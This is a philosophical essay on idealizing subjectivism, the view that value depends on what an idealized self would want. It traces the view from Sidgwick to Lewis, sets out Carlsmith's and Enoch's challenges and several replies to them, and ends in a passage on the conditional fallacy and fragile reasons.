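# The limits of idealized values: why approximating an ideal self cannot settle what to value

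## The view that an idealized self determines what is valuable

Idealizing subjectivism is the view that value depends on what the person concerned would want, care about or endorse under better conditions, for example if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through calmly, rather than on her current attitudes. The view has a long history in moral philosophy, especially in the theory of well-being, where Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls, R. M. Hare and Peter Railton among the philosophers who worked out or endorsed some version of it.

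Subjectivism holds that things are valuable because people have favourable attitudes towards them. Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that we judge a thing good because we desire it, rather than the other way round. The simplest modern form of subjectivism is a theory of well-being, which says that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, points out that getting what she wants only requires that it happen, and she need not feel anything when it does. Objectivists about well-being think instead that some things, perhaps knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whatever her attitude to them.

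The plain form runs into trouble because people want things out of ignorance, confusion or weakness. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. Conversely, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though she would love it. Heathwood describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so counting only desires for ends does not solve the problem. The standard repair is to look instead at what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated the facts.

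Heathwood himself doubts that the repair is necessary. He argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as the desire not to feel sick. That seems a good answer about the pie, but it helps less when someone's mistake is in her ends, as when she would reject an aim if she saw where it came from or what it implied. Most idealizers want to count that as a mistake too.

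### The definition, clause by clause

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, defines idealizing subjectivism broadly enough to cover nearly all versions of the view. On his definition, something is intrinsically valuable, relative to a person, if and only if, and because, she would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure.

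"Intrinsically" restricts the claim to what is valuable for its own sake. The claim covers money only indirectly, since people mostly want money for what it buys. "Relative to a person" means, in Carlsmith's usage, that the thing gives that person reasons to act. It doesn't imply that anyone else has those reasons. If two people would still care about different things after the same idealization, then different things are valuable relative to each of them, and neither is mistaken.

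The term "evaluative attitudes" is deliberately broad, covering desires, cares, judgments of value, endorsements, commitments and plans. Versions of the view differ over which of these they use, and the choice matters because people often desire what they would never endorse. The word "would" means that nobody has to go through the procedure and the idealized self need never exist. On this view, a statement about what is valuable for someone is a statement about how she would respond in circumstances she will probably never be in, which is why she can be wrong about it.

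The definition leaves the "idealization procedure" for each philosopher to specify. Carlsmith mentions having full access to the relevant information, imagining it vividly, reflecting and arguing at length, removing biases, removing attitudes the person does not want to have, gaining intelligence, willpower or empathy, and becoming consistent. Until someone chooses among these, the definition is a template for theories and does not settle any particular case.

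The words "and because" separate the view from one of its main rivals, realism. A realist, in the sense that matters here, thinks that some things are valuable independently of what anyone's attitudes are or would be. She can still accept the "if and only if", and agree that a fully informed person would value all and only the valuable things, because she thinks that such a person would know, for example, that friendship is valuable. But she rejects the subjectivist's explanation. She thinks the ideal self values friendship because it is valuable, whereas the idealizing subjectivist thinks it is valuable because the ideal self values it.

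Sobel contrasts grounding, which can also be called constituting, with tracking. An attitude tracks a value that exists independently of it, and constitutes a value that exists because of it. The difference is roughly that between an opinion poll and an election. A poll tracks support for a candidate and can be wrong, whereas the votes constitute the victory, since winning is just having enough votes. The realist sees the ideal self as something like a very good poll, while the idealizing subjectivist sees it as something like the election itself.

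Even if every human being, suitably idealized, would come to care about the same things, that would not settle whether subjectivism or realism is right. As Carlsmith notes, a subjectivist can accept this agreement and remain a subjectivist, as long as she thinks it explains why those things are valuable. A realist would take it as a sign that everyone had found the truth.

Realists and idealizing subjectivists disagree about people with strange values. Rawls imagined a gifted man who devotes his life to counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. An idealizer may hope that he would lose interest if he fully appreciated his other options, but Heathwood finds it hard to see why full and vivid information must always have that effect. Carlsmith concedes much worse cases, such as agents who are perfectly coherent and informed and who want to eat bricks or to maximize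 suffering. A realist can say that such an agent is missing something about what matters. The idealizing subjectivist has to allow that at least some of these agents are making no mistake relative to their own values, though she can still oppose them on the basis of hers.

### From Sidgwick to Lewis

The idea took shape in Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (last edition 1907). Sidgwick reasoned that if we understand "good" in terms of desire, we must identify it with what is desirable, not with what people actually desire. By "desirable" he meant what a person would desire if she judged it attainable by voluntary action and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like. The strength of that desire would match the degree of desirability. "Desirable" in this sense does not necessarily mean what people ought to desire.

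Sidgwick's forecast corrects for ignorance, including ignorance of how things will feel. He included the clause about attainability because a prudent person learns to suppress desires for things she cannot get, such as fine weather or perfect health, but still thinks them just as good. Sidgwick set out the account carefully but, according to Heathwood, did not adopt it in the end.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applied the idealization to whole lives rather than single desires. On his account, a person's good is determined by the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection, having reviewed all the relevant facts and considered what it would be like to carry out the various plans. She picks the plan that would best realize her more fundamental desires. The account idealizes her deliberation, which starts from those desires. A desire that looks reasonable alone may therefore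 be left out of the plan because it fits badly with everything else she wants to do.

Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests desires through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Murphy (1999) quotes his description of it as the "whole process of confronting desires with relevant information". A desire is rational if it would survive this process or arise from it. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that the person draws on the accepted science of the day, publicly accessible evidence and logic, and repeatedly and vividly pictures every item of this information that could have a specific effect on their desires. Brandt described the reflection as value-free, so desires change through exposure to facts and logic, not through anyone's judgment of them.

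Brandt also required less information than most of his successors. Rosati (1995) observes that his patient needs only the information available to him, and that moving from there to full information is a natural response to fairly obvious objections. For example, someone in 1920 who wanted to take up smoking might well have kept the desire after cognitive psychotherapy, because scientists had not yet linked cigarettes to lung cancer.

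Railton took that further step in 1986. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) reproduces the main passage from his paper "Moral Realism". Railton starts with an actual person, A, and imagines an idealized version of him, A+. A+ has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of his own body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history, and of the laws that govern them. He also makes no errors in choosing means to his ends. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. What A+ wants for himself is not relevant, because becoming A+ changes a person, and what suits A+ may not be good for A. This makes A+ an ideal advisor, whereas Sidgwick's forecaster was simply a better-informed chooser. Loeb (1995) adds that Railton went on to build an account of moral rightness on this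 account of a person's good.

Railton called himself a realist, but his view is compatible with idealizing subjectivism as Carlsmith defines it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes value on Railton's account as consisting in natural facts that are independent of subjective opinion. What A+ would want for A is such a fact, since A's opinion about it does not change it. But it is a fact about someone's attitudes, and a realist in the stronger sense used above would say that value does not come from attitudes at all. Nearly forty years after Railton proposed the analysis, Zhuang doubts that it can achieve everything Railton wanted from it.

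According to Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his 1989 symposium paper, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. This biconditional does not include the claim that things are values because we would be disposed to value them, but Lewis adds that claim by offering the biconditional as a reduction of facts about value to facts about our psychology. As Sobel reads him, the ideal valuer needs completely accurate powers of imagination but does not need to know every true proposition. Someone wondering whether a life of solitude is a value has to imagine that life as it would really be, but does not need to know irrelevant facts such as the atomic weight of cobalt.

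Lewis also wrote "we" where the others wrote about one person at a time, and he counted who "we" are among the questions he had to answer. His theory ties value to our dispositions without quite implying that different things would have been values if we had been disposed differently, but he admitted that "it comes too close for comfort".

These five accounts set different standards. The person who has completed Brandt's therapy knows the publicly available information, A+ knows everything about himself and his situation, and Lewis's valuer may know comparatively little but imagines it perfectly. The same person, idealized in each of these ways in turn, might end up wanting different things.

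### Which mistakes are mistakes about means

Carlsmith illustrates the attraction of idealizing with eight people who seem to be getting something wrong. Alfred, for example, wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot without consciousness. Betty feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she realized that her passion came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in with her peers. Cindy tries to increase average utility but would switch to total utility if she knew more about what the average view implies. Denny is leaning towards buying a $10,000 piano, although he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation. He would give it if he pictured those lives more vividly.

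Ernesto is pinned by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He really does not want to do it, but he would want himself to if he could step back and reflect. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and she pays each time she swaps tickets. Giovanni believes that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the third. Harriet has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she did not have this desire.

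Carlsmith thinks that Alfred's case is basically the only one that is straightforwardly a mistake about means, and working through three of the cases supports this. The cases look alike on a quick reading because in each of them a better-placed version of the person would have a different attitude.

Alfred has an end, the happiness of a conscious animal, and a false belief about how to bring it about. He takes Doggo to the park and thinks that he is making a puppy happy. Replace the false belief with a true one and the trips to the park lose their point, while the end stays exactly where it was. Nobody needs to consult a hypothetical Alfred to find out what he cares about. (This does assume that he cares about Doggo as a creature that can be happy. If he would love the machine anyway, the case gets harder.)

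Cindy's case is different. Take ten people in torment, each with a well-being of −100, and add ten more at −90, whose lives are also terrible. The average rises from −100 to −95, so the world has improved according to the average view, even though the total falls from −1,000 to −1,900. Suppose Cindy sees this and gives up the average view. She has worked out a consequence of her own principle and found it unacceptable. She was not wrong about how to raise the average, and she has no new empirical evidence. Another person could do the same sum and keep the principle, so the arithmetic alone does not show that Cindy was mistaken. If the idealizer is right, her earlier view was a mistake relative to her because she would give it up.

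One could try to treat Cindy's case like Alfred's by supposing that she has a deeper goal, such as following whatever moral theory she would find most plausible, and that average utilitarianism is a poor means to it. She may have that goal. But the evidence for it is how she would react on reflection, so the hypothetical Cindy is again determining what the actual Cindy was aiming for.

Harriet need not have any false beliefs. She may know precisely how much her co-worker would suffer and like the prospect for that reason. Her wish that he suffer conflicts with her wish not to have that wish, and learning more about him may change neither. Some formulations may handle her case while others do not. Vividly imagining the suffering, as in Lewis's formulation, could put her off cruelty or make her want it more. Railton's advisor considers what he would want his actual self to want, which at least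 addresses Harriet's objection to her own wish. But the advisor will side with her better wish only if that wish has survived the idealization and outweighed the other.

Much the same is true of the remaining five. Ernesto's case is closest to Alfred's, since cutting off the hand is a means to staying alive, but he already knows that. Francene is losing money that she presumably wants, but no fact about the three cities settles which of her preferences should go. In each case the procedure has to work out what a person's ends are from attitudes that are in some disorder, not just supply the means to ends that are already settled. Carlsmith suspects that the view owes too much of its appeal to people assuming that the other cases are like Alfred's. That seems fair, since almost everyone, including realists, agrees that Alfred is wrong about Doggo, so his case is poor evidence for idealizing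 subjectivism in particular.

### What draws people to the view

Idealizing subjectivism also appeals to the many philosophers who find it hard to believe in values that exist regardless of what anyone cares about, and hard to see how such values would fit with what the sciences describe. These philosophers also do not want to say that something is good for a person just because she wants it, and the view lets them avoid both positions. Betty can ask whether her cause is worth her time, and can get the answer wrong, because the answer depends on a reaction she has not yet had. Lewis emphasized that his theory uses only entities and distinctions that we need to believe in anyway.

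The view also resembles what people do when they are unsure, which is to ask what they would think if they understood the situation better or were less angry. Realists ask these questions too, but they take the answers as evidence of what is valuable, so the habit supports neither view over the other.

The other main attraction of the view is that it links value to motivation. Railton thought that something can be good in itself for a person only if it would appeal to him to some extent, either as he is now or once he was rational and understood what it was. Heathwood suspects that many people find this intuitively right, and it is odd to claim to have benefited someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will.

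Michael Smith argues for the link in his part of Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*. He starts from three claims that seem to conflict. Judging an act right seems to involve holding a belief. The judgment also seems to bring some motivation with it. But on the account of the mind that Smith takes from Hume, motivation requires a desire, and beliefs and desires are separate things that can occur without each other. Some philosophers respond by denying that the judgment itself brings motivation. They say that upbringing happens to give most of us a desire to do what we believe we should.

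Smith thinks this cannot be right about evaluative judgments in general, because of how deliberation works. We weigh which options are desirable in order to act on the conclusion. If a person could coherently conclude that an option was desirable and then ask "so what?", it is unclear what further thought could move her. Adding a general desire to do desirable things only restates the link that needed explaining. Smith allows that despair, illness or exhaustion can break this link, so he claims only that someone who judges an option desirable is either motivated to take it or irrational.

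Lewis's account belongs to a family called dispositional theories, which are meant to keep all three claims. On such a theory, to judge something valuable is to believe that one would be disposed to take a favourable attitude towards it under suitable conditions. This belief can be true or false, but it is about the person's own motivation, because the favourable attitude is a kind of desire. Realists who place value outside all attitudes have to explain the link to motivation in some other way.

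It is unclear how much this helps the idealizer. The account appeals to what would motivate an ideal self, but the actual person has to act, and she may be indifferent to what her better-informed self would love. David Enoch therefore asks why her idealized attitudes should outrank her actual ones if the view's attraction was its closeness to the person. Carlsmith also lists the view's attractions without claiming that it delivers them.

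If an idealized self determines what is valuable, an obvious way to live by this view is to work out as best one can what one's ideal self would value and correct one's own attitudes to match, much as a realist tries to bring her opinions into line with the true values. The standard would originate in the person, but in practice it would lie outside her, and each choice would be a better or worse guess at it. Carlsmith, who had considered idealizing subjectivism something like a best guess about the nature of value, came to think that nobody can go on only approximating an ideal self forever, because at some point a person has to create her values by choosing. Whether he is right depends on what the ideal self is, whether there is only one, and what that self would have to go on when deciding what to value.

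## Why idealized attitudes should outrank actual ones

Anyone who corrects her attitudes to match an ideal self's must think the ideal self's attitudes have an authority her own lack. Realists can say that the ideal self knows more about what is valuable, but idealizing subjectivists need another explanation. David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that they don't have a good one.

His main example is a watch. Looking at a watch is a sensible way to find out the time, and it is more reliable if the owner charges the battery and has the mechanism cleaned. Doing so makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, so a neglected watch can be wrong. Suppose instead that the time did depend on the watch, so that it was ten past three whenever the hands pointed there. Then, in words that Sobel quotes from Enoch, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading". If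 the battery died, it would stay ten past three, and the owner would not be mistaken about the time. She would have no reason to recharge the battery, or at least not the reason people normally have.

Applied to value, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Idealizing subjectivists hold that a person's idealized attitudes constitute what is valuable for her, and do not merely track it.
2. A subjectivist who passes over the person's actual attitudes in favour of idealized ones owes a reason for doing so.
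3. The natural reason for improving a procedure is that the improved version is better at tracking something independent of it.
4. Since she denies that there is anything independent to track, the subjectivist cannot give this reason.
5. The other reasons she might give are either ad hoc or assume that value is independent of attitudes after all.
6. So she has no good reason to idealize.

Philosophers disagree about whether subjectivists owe a special reason for ranking idealized attitudes above actual ones, and about whether they can provide one.

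Enoch thinks subjectivists owe an explanation of why idealized attitudes should outrank actual ones, because the ideas that draw people to subjectivism are about actual people. Bernard Williams held that a person's reasons must be able to explain what she does, and Railton that what is good for someone must suit or engage him. According to Enoch, the only behaviour there is to explain is that of actual people. He says subjectivists start with actual attitudes and idealize only to patch the theory when it gives the wrong verdicts about cases.

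Enoch allows, for the sake of argument, that the patched theory gets all the cases right, but he thinks this is not enough, since many different theories could be built to fit the same verdicts. Lewis appeals to the ordinary habit of imagining a thing more fully when one is unsure about it. Enoch answers that ordinary thinking about value is at least implicitly realist. People trust the desires they have after imagining a thing fully because they believe, perhaps falsely, that doing so helps them find out its independent value.

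Enoch concedes that his arguments do not count against a subjectivist theory that treats ordinary thinking about value as confused and offers a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. This is a large concession, because many prominent idealizers, including Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton, offered their theories in this spirit, as Sobel points out. But a philosopher revising our practice has to decide which parts to keep, so it is still worth asking what idealizing is for.

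### Correcting beliefs about means

Suppose Marta, a marine biologist, is offered a post on a research ship. She wants to do the research and to be near her father, who is getting frail, and she wants each for its own sake. She believes the ship comes home every few weeks, but it stays away for two years. Once she corrects this factual error, she will face a conflict between two final ends.

Her false belief is easy to correct without consulting an ideal self. Like the mistake Carlsmith's Alfred makes about his robot puppy, it concerns only how to get something she already wants.

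Sobel reports Donald Hubin's proposal that subjectivists should count only a person's actual intrinsic desires, and that information matters because it shows how to satisfy them. If someone gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, her disappointment suggests that she never intrinsically desired it. Sobel thinks this makes the appeal to actual desires much more palatable, and that it may handle cases as well as idealization does.

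Enoch was not satisfied with this either. He asked why intrinsic desires should count when others do not, and said that Hubin faces a challenge "exactly analogous" to the one idealizers face. That seems too strong. Someone who wants a thing purely as a means wants it for the sake of something else, and she herself has no further use for it if it would not bring that other thing about. A subjectivist can say this without appealing to anything beyond the person's own attitudes.

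But the answer justifies very little idealization. It supports only correcting a person's beliefs about how to achieve the ends they already have. When Marta learns how long the voyages last, she discovers that she cannot have both things she wants, and the answer gives her no basis for deciding which to give up.

### Seeing the option as it is

Sobel tries to justify more than this. He agrees with Enoch that idealization has a point only if there is already some fact to get right, but he thinks Enoch has overlooked facts about what an option would be like. How it would feel to live on the ship for two years is one such fact, and it is not a fact about value. If Marta wants the post while picturing something quite different, her desire is in a sense for the post as she falsely imagines it. A subjectivist who thinks that wanting a thing makes it good for a person needs to know whether she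 really wants that thing. Sobel proposes that she does if she would keep or form the desire once she had a complete and accurate idea of what the thing is like.

He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. To let her taste what is actually in the cup, the testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first sample. They can run the test double-blind. Nobody needs to know beforehand which flavour should win, or to believe in a best flavour independent of her liking.

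Sobel also replies to the suspicion that idealizers rig their theories to get answers they already believe in. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what the ideal self in a full-information account would want. Someone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to predict.

Against the claim that subjectivists should start with actual desires, Sobel argues that Enoch misdescribes what Railton and Williams wanted. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that would not be "intolerably alienating", and people do not generally feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might not be one's own. Williams wanted to allow that people sometimes fail to be motivated by their reasons, which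 would be impossible if reasons depended on whatever moves them at the time. Sobel adds that if every actual desire counts, so do those a person wishes she did not have, such as an addict's craving, which makes the theory more alienating than the one it was meant to improve on.

This last argument seems right, and it weakens Enoch's claim that actual attitudes are the default. But it shows only that the subjectivist is free to look elsewhere. The positive case for informed desires rests on the thought about what one really wants. That thought works well when a desire is based on a false picture, as when Marta imagines the ship as a sort of floating university. It is less clear what to say about someone who doesn't want a flavour she has never tasted, since she has no desire that is mistaken about its object. Sobel says that the flavour suits her anyway because she would like it if she tried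 it, and parents do say "try it, you might like it". This is plausible, but a follower of Hubin can explain it more simply by saying that she already wants to eat things she enjoys and doesn't know that this flavour is one of them. Sobel mentions that a referee raised this worry about the ice cream test.

The reply supports giving the ideal self whatever information and experience she needs to know what her options would be like, and Sobel says that an idealization that cannot provide this loses its rationale. The reply does not obviously support making her cleverer, more strong-willed or more sympathetic, or removing the desires she would rather not have, unless she needs these changes to see the options accurately. It also does not require her to know facts that have no bearing on what the options are like.

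Suppose Marta has a perfect forecast of life on the ship and of life near her father. If one desire fades, the forecast has settled the matter. If both survive and one is plainly stronger, a subjectivist can say that the stronger one wins, but this relies on the general idea that stronger desires confer more value, which any subjectivist can use with or without a forecast. If Marta sees both lives accurately and remains torn, then both desires are really for their objects, and Sobel's reason for preferring some desires to others doesn't favor either one.

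Sobel mentions a second, Humean rationale. On this view, we use reason to discover what is true or false, and desires are neither. Reason has influenced a desire as much as it can when the desire is formed with complete and accurate information, so the person who has that desire is more fully rational. This would justify giving the ideal self far more information than a forecast requires. It helps even less with conflicts between final ends, because reason can't contribute anything more once all the facts are known. Sobel sets this rationale aside, partly because Lewis and Williams required much less than full information and so probably had a different one in mind.

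Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, he returns to the puzzle that philosophers who think our responses constitute normative facts rarely count all of our actual responses, and instead privilege some. One could press this puzzle against Sobel by asking why a desire should have more authority because it is accurate about its object. Accuracy is clearly a virtue in a belief, since beliefs are supposed to be true, but a desire that survives accurate information may be better informed without being more important. Sobel can answer that subjectivists were always interested in what people want, and that informed desires are the best guide to this. But then informed desires seem to track something about the person as she already is, and the more Sobel's answer relies on this, the closer his position comes to Hubin's.

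### The comparison with colour

Another answer to Enoch is that we already idealize about some things that plainly depend on our responses. Marko Jurjako, in *Normative reasons*, suggests colour as an example. Suppose that to be red is just to look red to ordinary people in ordinary daylight. A white van parked under an orange street lamp looks orange, but nobody concludes that it has turned orange. We discount how it looks under the lamp, even though on this theory its colour is just how it looks to people in the right conditions. Jurjako argues that a theory of reasons can meet Enoch's objection if it can distinguish appearance from reality in this way.

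The comparison does show that something can depend on our responses without depending on every response. So the watch may be a misleading example. Enoch's imagined case rules out mistakes by making the time at each moment whatever the watch then reads. If the time were instead whatever the watch would show when working normally, a stopped watch would show the wrong time.

But the comparison supports relying on normal conditions, which are far from ideal ones. Nobody thinks the van's real colour is the one it would have for a creature with perfect eyesight and complete knowledge of optics. By analogy, Marta should discount what she wants when she is drunk, exhausted or furious with her father, but the analogy gives no reason to prefer what she would want if she knew everything. It also doesn't explain why daylight, rather than the light of street lamps, is the right condition for seeing colours.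 Presumably people settled on daylight for the practical reason that it is common and lets them agree with one another, and one would have to find a similar reason for treating some conditions as the right ones for judging value.

The comparison with colour also helps little when ends conflict. In *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, Jaffro objects to Michael Smith's related view that moral reasons are those that would motivate ideal agents. He argues that recognizing something as morally desirable is not a response in the way that seeing a colour is, because a responsible person appreciates values and reasons in the light of many moral considerations. Jaffro is writing about morality, but his point also applies to Marta, who has to compare two things that matter to her. Seeing each in a better light is only part of comparing them.

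Philosophers still debate whether response-dependence is worth defending. Jurjako's book *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* develops a response-dependent account of reasons within a scientific understanding of the natural and social world. In *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, Sun (2026) thinks Jurjako should say more about why such an account is better than one on which reasons do not depend on our responses. Jurjako (2026) replies to Sun and three other critics in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, where he discusses how to justify a response-dependent view and how naturalism favours subjectivist theories of reasons.

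Enoch admits that if the concerns behind subjectivism were neutral between actual and idealized responses, the idealized theory's better verdicts would be reason enough to prefer it. The naturalist's concerns do look neutral in this way. What Marta would want if she were well informed is as much a matter of her psychology as what she wants now, and neither requires any values beyond the facts that science studies. So Enoch's challenge is a bigger problem for philosophers who became subjectivists because they wanted a close tie between value and actual motivation than for those who did so because they found independent values hard to believe in.

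The naturalist may therefore choose the idealization that best fits our verdicts about cases. But this supports the idealization only in cases where we have verdicts. Most people are confident that it would not be good for someone to marry a person she will be miserable with. They aren't confident about whether Marta should go to sea, and two idealizations could agree about every clear case and still imply opposite answers about hers.

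### Idealizing to avoid trouble

Even if a watch determined the time, its owner might have some reason to repair it. If a village decreed that the time is whatever the church clock shows, and the clock stopped every afternoon, the villagers could not be wrong about the time, but they would find it very hard to arrange a meeting. They would have a good reason to mend the clock that has nothing to do with accuracy. Enoch allows for this, since he says only that the watch's owner would lack the usual reason.

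In *Fittingness and Idealization*, Antti Kauppinen gives an answer of this type, which he traces to David Hume and Adam Smith. We have immediate responses to people and things, such as admiration, envy and anger. If we simply act on them, we get into trouble by our own standards. Kauppinen's examples include ill health, garish wallpaper, a broken marriage and a distrustful community. So we learn to discount the responses we have in some circumstances and to defer to those of people with certain qualities. A point of view is ideal when adopting it most reliably avoids these problems. We identify the ideal without appealing to independent values or choosing it to match verdicts we already hold.

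Different kinds of trouble call for different ideals. People who judge everything by their own interests end up quarrelling, and Kauppinen suggests the remedy is to take the point of view of an informed, impartial and sympathetic spectator. For boredom and bad taste, the remedy is the point of view of an experienced and unprejudiced critic. A person who keeps frustrating her own aims needs to gather information, consider how her actions will affect the satisfaction of her later desires, and make her attitudes more coherent. Kauppinen thinks Sobel's reply, even if it succeeds, covers at best one aspect of this last ideal and cannot be extended to moral or aesthetic value.

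Kauppinen's own answer justifies a wider range of corrections than the others do, including impartiality and coherence as well as information. It also explains why people trust desires based on close acquaintance, since desires based on poor acquaintance, he says, lead to choices that don't satisfy for very long. But it makes the amount of correction depend on trouble, by which he means outcomes that we do not desire and are motivated to avoid. Our actual desires therefore determine what needs correcting. Marta has good reason to find out how long the ship stays away. She may have no such reason to learn about every other career she might have had, if not knowing about them will never bother her. Kauppinen says that we reach the prudential point of view by taking such steps "to the limit", but the last steps may not help even if the first few do.

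Kauppinen comes closest to dealing with conflicts between ends when the ends belong to different people. He thinks the function of moral evaluation is to avoid conflict between people with competing goals, and an impartial spectator can help them get along. Conflicts within one person are harder to deal with. Marta will do badly if she accepts the post, resigns after a month, and ends up with neither the research nor much of her father's trust, so she has a practical reason to make up her mind. But deciding firmly for either the ship or her father would avoid that outcome equally well. Similarly, Carlsmith's traveller with circular preferences about three cities would stop losing money if she gave up any one of those preferences.

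Kauppinen discusses ideal points of view that disagree. A work may excite a young woman and annoy an old man, even when both are excellent critics, and Kauppinen says that each then has their own standard. This doesn't help Marta, because both of her ends belong to the standard that is supposed to be hers.

### Idealization as part of valuing

All of these replies start with the attitudes a person has and look for a reason to favor different ones. Dale Dorsey thinks that both critics and defenders have failed to see that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He argues that the central idea of subjectivism requires us to idealize a person's attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

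His positive view illustrates the alternative. Kelley's *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* describes it as an idealized theory of valuing based on judgments, on which a person values something if, and because, she would have a certain belief about it under suitable conditions. Idealization is then part of what it is to value something. The question of why Marta's ideal self should overrule what Marta values doesn't arise, because what she values already depends on what she would believe under those conditions. Her passing urges and hasty opinions are evidence of what she values, but they can be misleading.

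This removes one version of Enoch's challenge, but a similar question arises about the word "valuing". It could also mean what a person wants most strongly today, or what she identifies with, so a subjectivist who prefers Dorsey's use must explain why value should depend on valuing in his sense. The subjectivist can reply that beliefs, unlike desires, are subject to standards such as consistency, and that a person who holds two inconsistent beliefs is under pressure to revise at least one. This gives such a subjectivist a reason to idealize for consistency apart from the trouble inconsistency causes.

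If Marta believed both that her father matters more than the research and that the research matters more than her father, consistency would help her a little, because she would have to drop one of these beliefs, though it would not tell her which. More likely she believes that both matter a great deal and has no belief about which matters more, which is consistent. To find out what she values, she would have to ask what she would come to believe, and it isn't clear what would lead her to one belief over the other. She can't discover which is more valuable for her independently of what she would believe, because on this theory there is no such fact.

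### What coming closer achieves

If value is independent of attitudes, someone who improves her judgment is in much the same position as a surveyor who remeasures a mountain with a better instrument. The surveyor does not need to explain why she wants a smaller error, because the mountain has a height and she wants to know it.

Marta can also try to get her ideal self right. If there is a fact about what she would want after some procedure, her guesses about it can be wrong, and she can improve them. In this limited sense, an idealizing subjectivist has a target that does not depend on her current opinion, and approximating it is not confused in the way that cleaning the time-making watch would be. But there are also facts about what Marta would want after a year in a convent, or after a long talk with a persuasive recruiter. She could estimate those just as carefully, and a better estimate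 would not by itself give her any reason to act on it. Getting closer to a hypothetical self has no point until she knows why that self matters.

The available answers give different reasons, so they differ on what counts as getting closer to the ideal self. If the purpose is to see her options as they are, Marta makes progress by talking to people who have spent two years on the ship. If the purpose is to avoid trouble, the same conversations might set her back, since an honest account of what she would be missing could make either choice harder to live with. If she only needs normal conditions, she can stop once she is sober and has slept. None of these answers supports the idea that every step towards a more informed, coherent and reflective self is an improvement.

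They do give Marta good reasons to correct a great deal. Any view requires her to correct errors about means, and Sobel makes a reasonable case for wanting an accurate picture of the options even when the mistake is not about means. Subjectivists can therefore defend approximation in many of the cases where people ordinarily practise it. The defence fails when Marta has the facts, pictures both lives accurately, and still wants two incompatible things, neither clearly more than the other. If a more ideal version of her would choose the ship, she needs some reason to treat that choice as the correction of a mistake, and so far she has only reasons to become better informed, calmer or more consistent.

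Sobel's reply also assumes that one person could have an accurate forecast of all the lives she might lead. He and other philosophers had earlier doubted that this makes sense, and he accepts that if it does not, full-information accounts have a problem, however well motivated they are.

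## Whether a fully informed advisor could exist

Idealizers who follow Railton treat the ideal self as an advisor, whose wishes for herself do not count. This solves a problem, but it requires her to understand lives very different from her own and choose among them for someone who understands much less.

### Why imitating an ideal self can be a mistake

Michael Smith used the case of a squash player, borrowed from Gary Watson, to show what is wrong with imitating one's fully rational self. The player has just lost badly and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would walk across the court to shake hands. The actual player should leave instead, because he would probably lash out once he was within reach.

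Smith holds that whether an action is desirable depends on whether the agent would desire it if he were fully rational. García Duque (2019) discusses two models of this requirement. On the example model, an angry player has reason to do what his fully rational self would do, while on the advice model he has reason to do what that self would want him to do given his anger.

The example model is an instance of a more general mistake, which Shope (1978) called the conditional fallacy. The mistake is to analyse a statement in terms of what would happen under some condition, while overlooking that the condition itself could change whether the statement is true. Suppose someone proposes that the snow in a field is untrodden if and only if a person who walked across it to check would find it untrodden. The snow may well be untrodden now, but walking across it would leave footprints, so the person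 would not find it untrodden.

Theories of value can go wrong by assuming that a person has reason to do only what her fully informed self would do. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to see a film and ought to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self would not bother, because she already knows. In *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, Robertson (2003) defines "naïve subjectivism" as the theory that a person has reason to do something if and only if she would be motivated to do it were she fully informed and fully rational. A fully informed person has nothing left to find out, so on this theory nobody ever has reason to find anything out.

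Sobel calls a reason fragile if the actual person has it and her ideal self lacks it. He imagines a food with such a peculiar taste that everyone who tries it is glad to have done so and never wants it again. Someone who has never tried the food has a reason to try it, but her ideal self has already tried it and has no reason to do so again. Robert Johnson gives the example of a deluded man who has reason to see a psychiatrist. If the man were rational, he would have no delusion and so would not need a psychiatrist.

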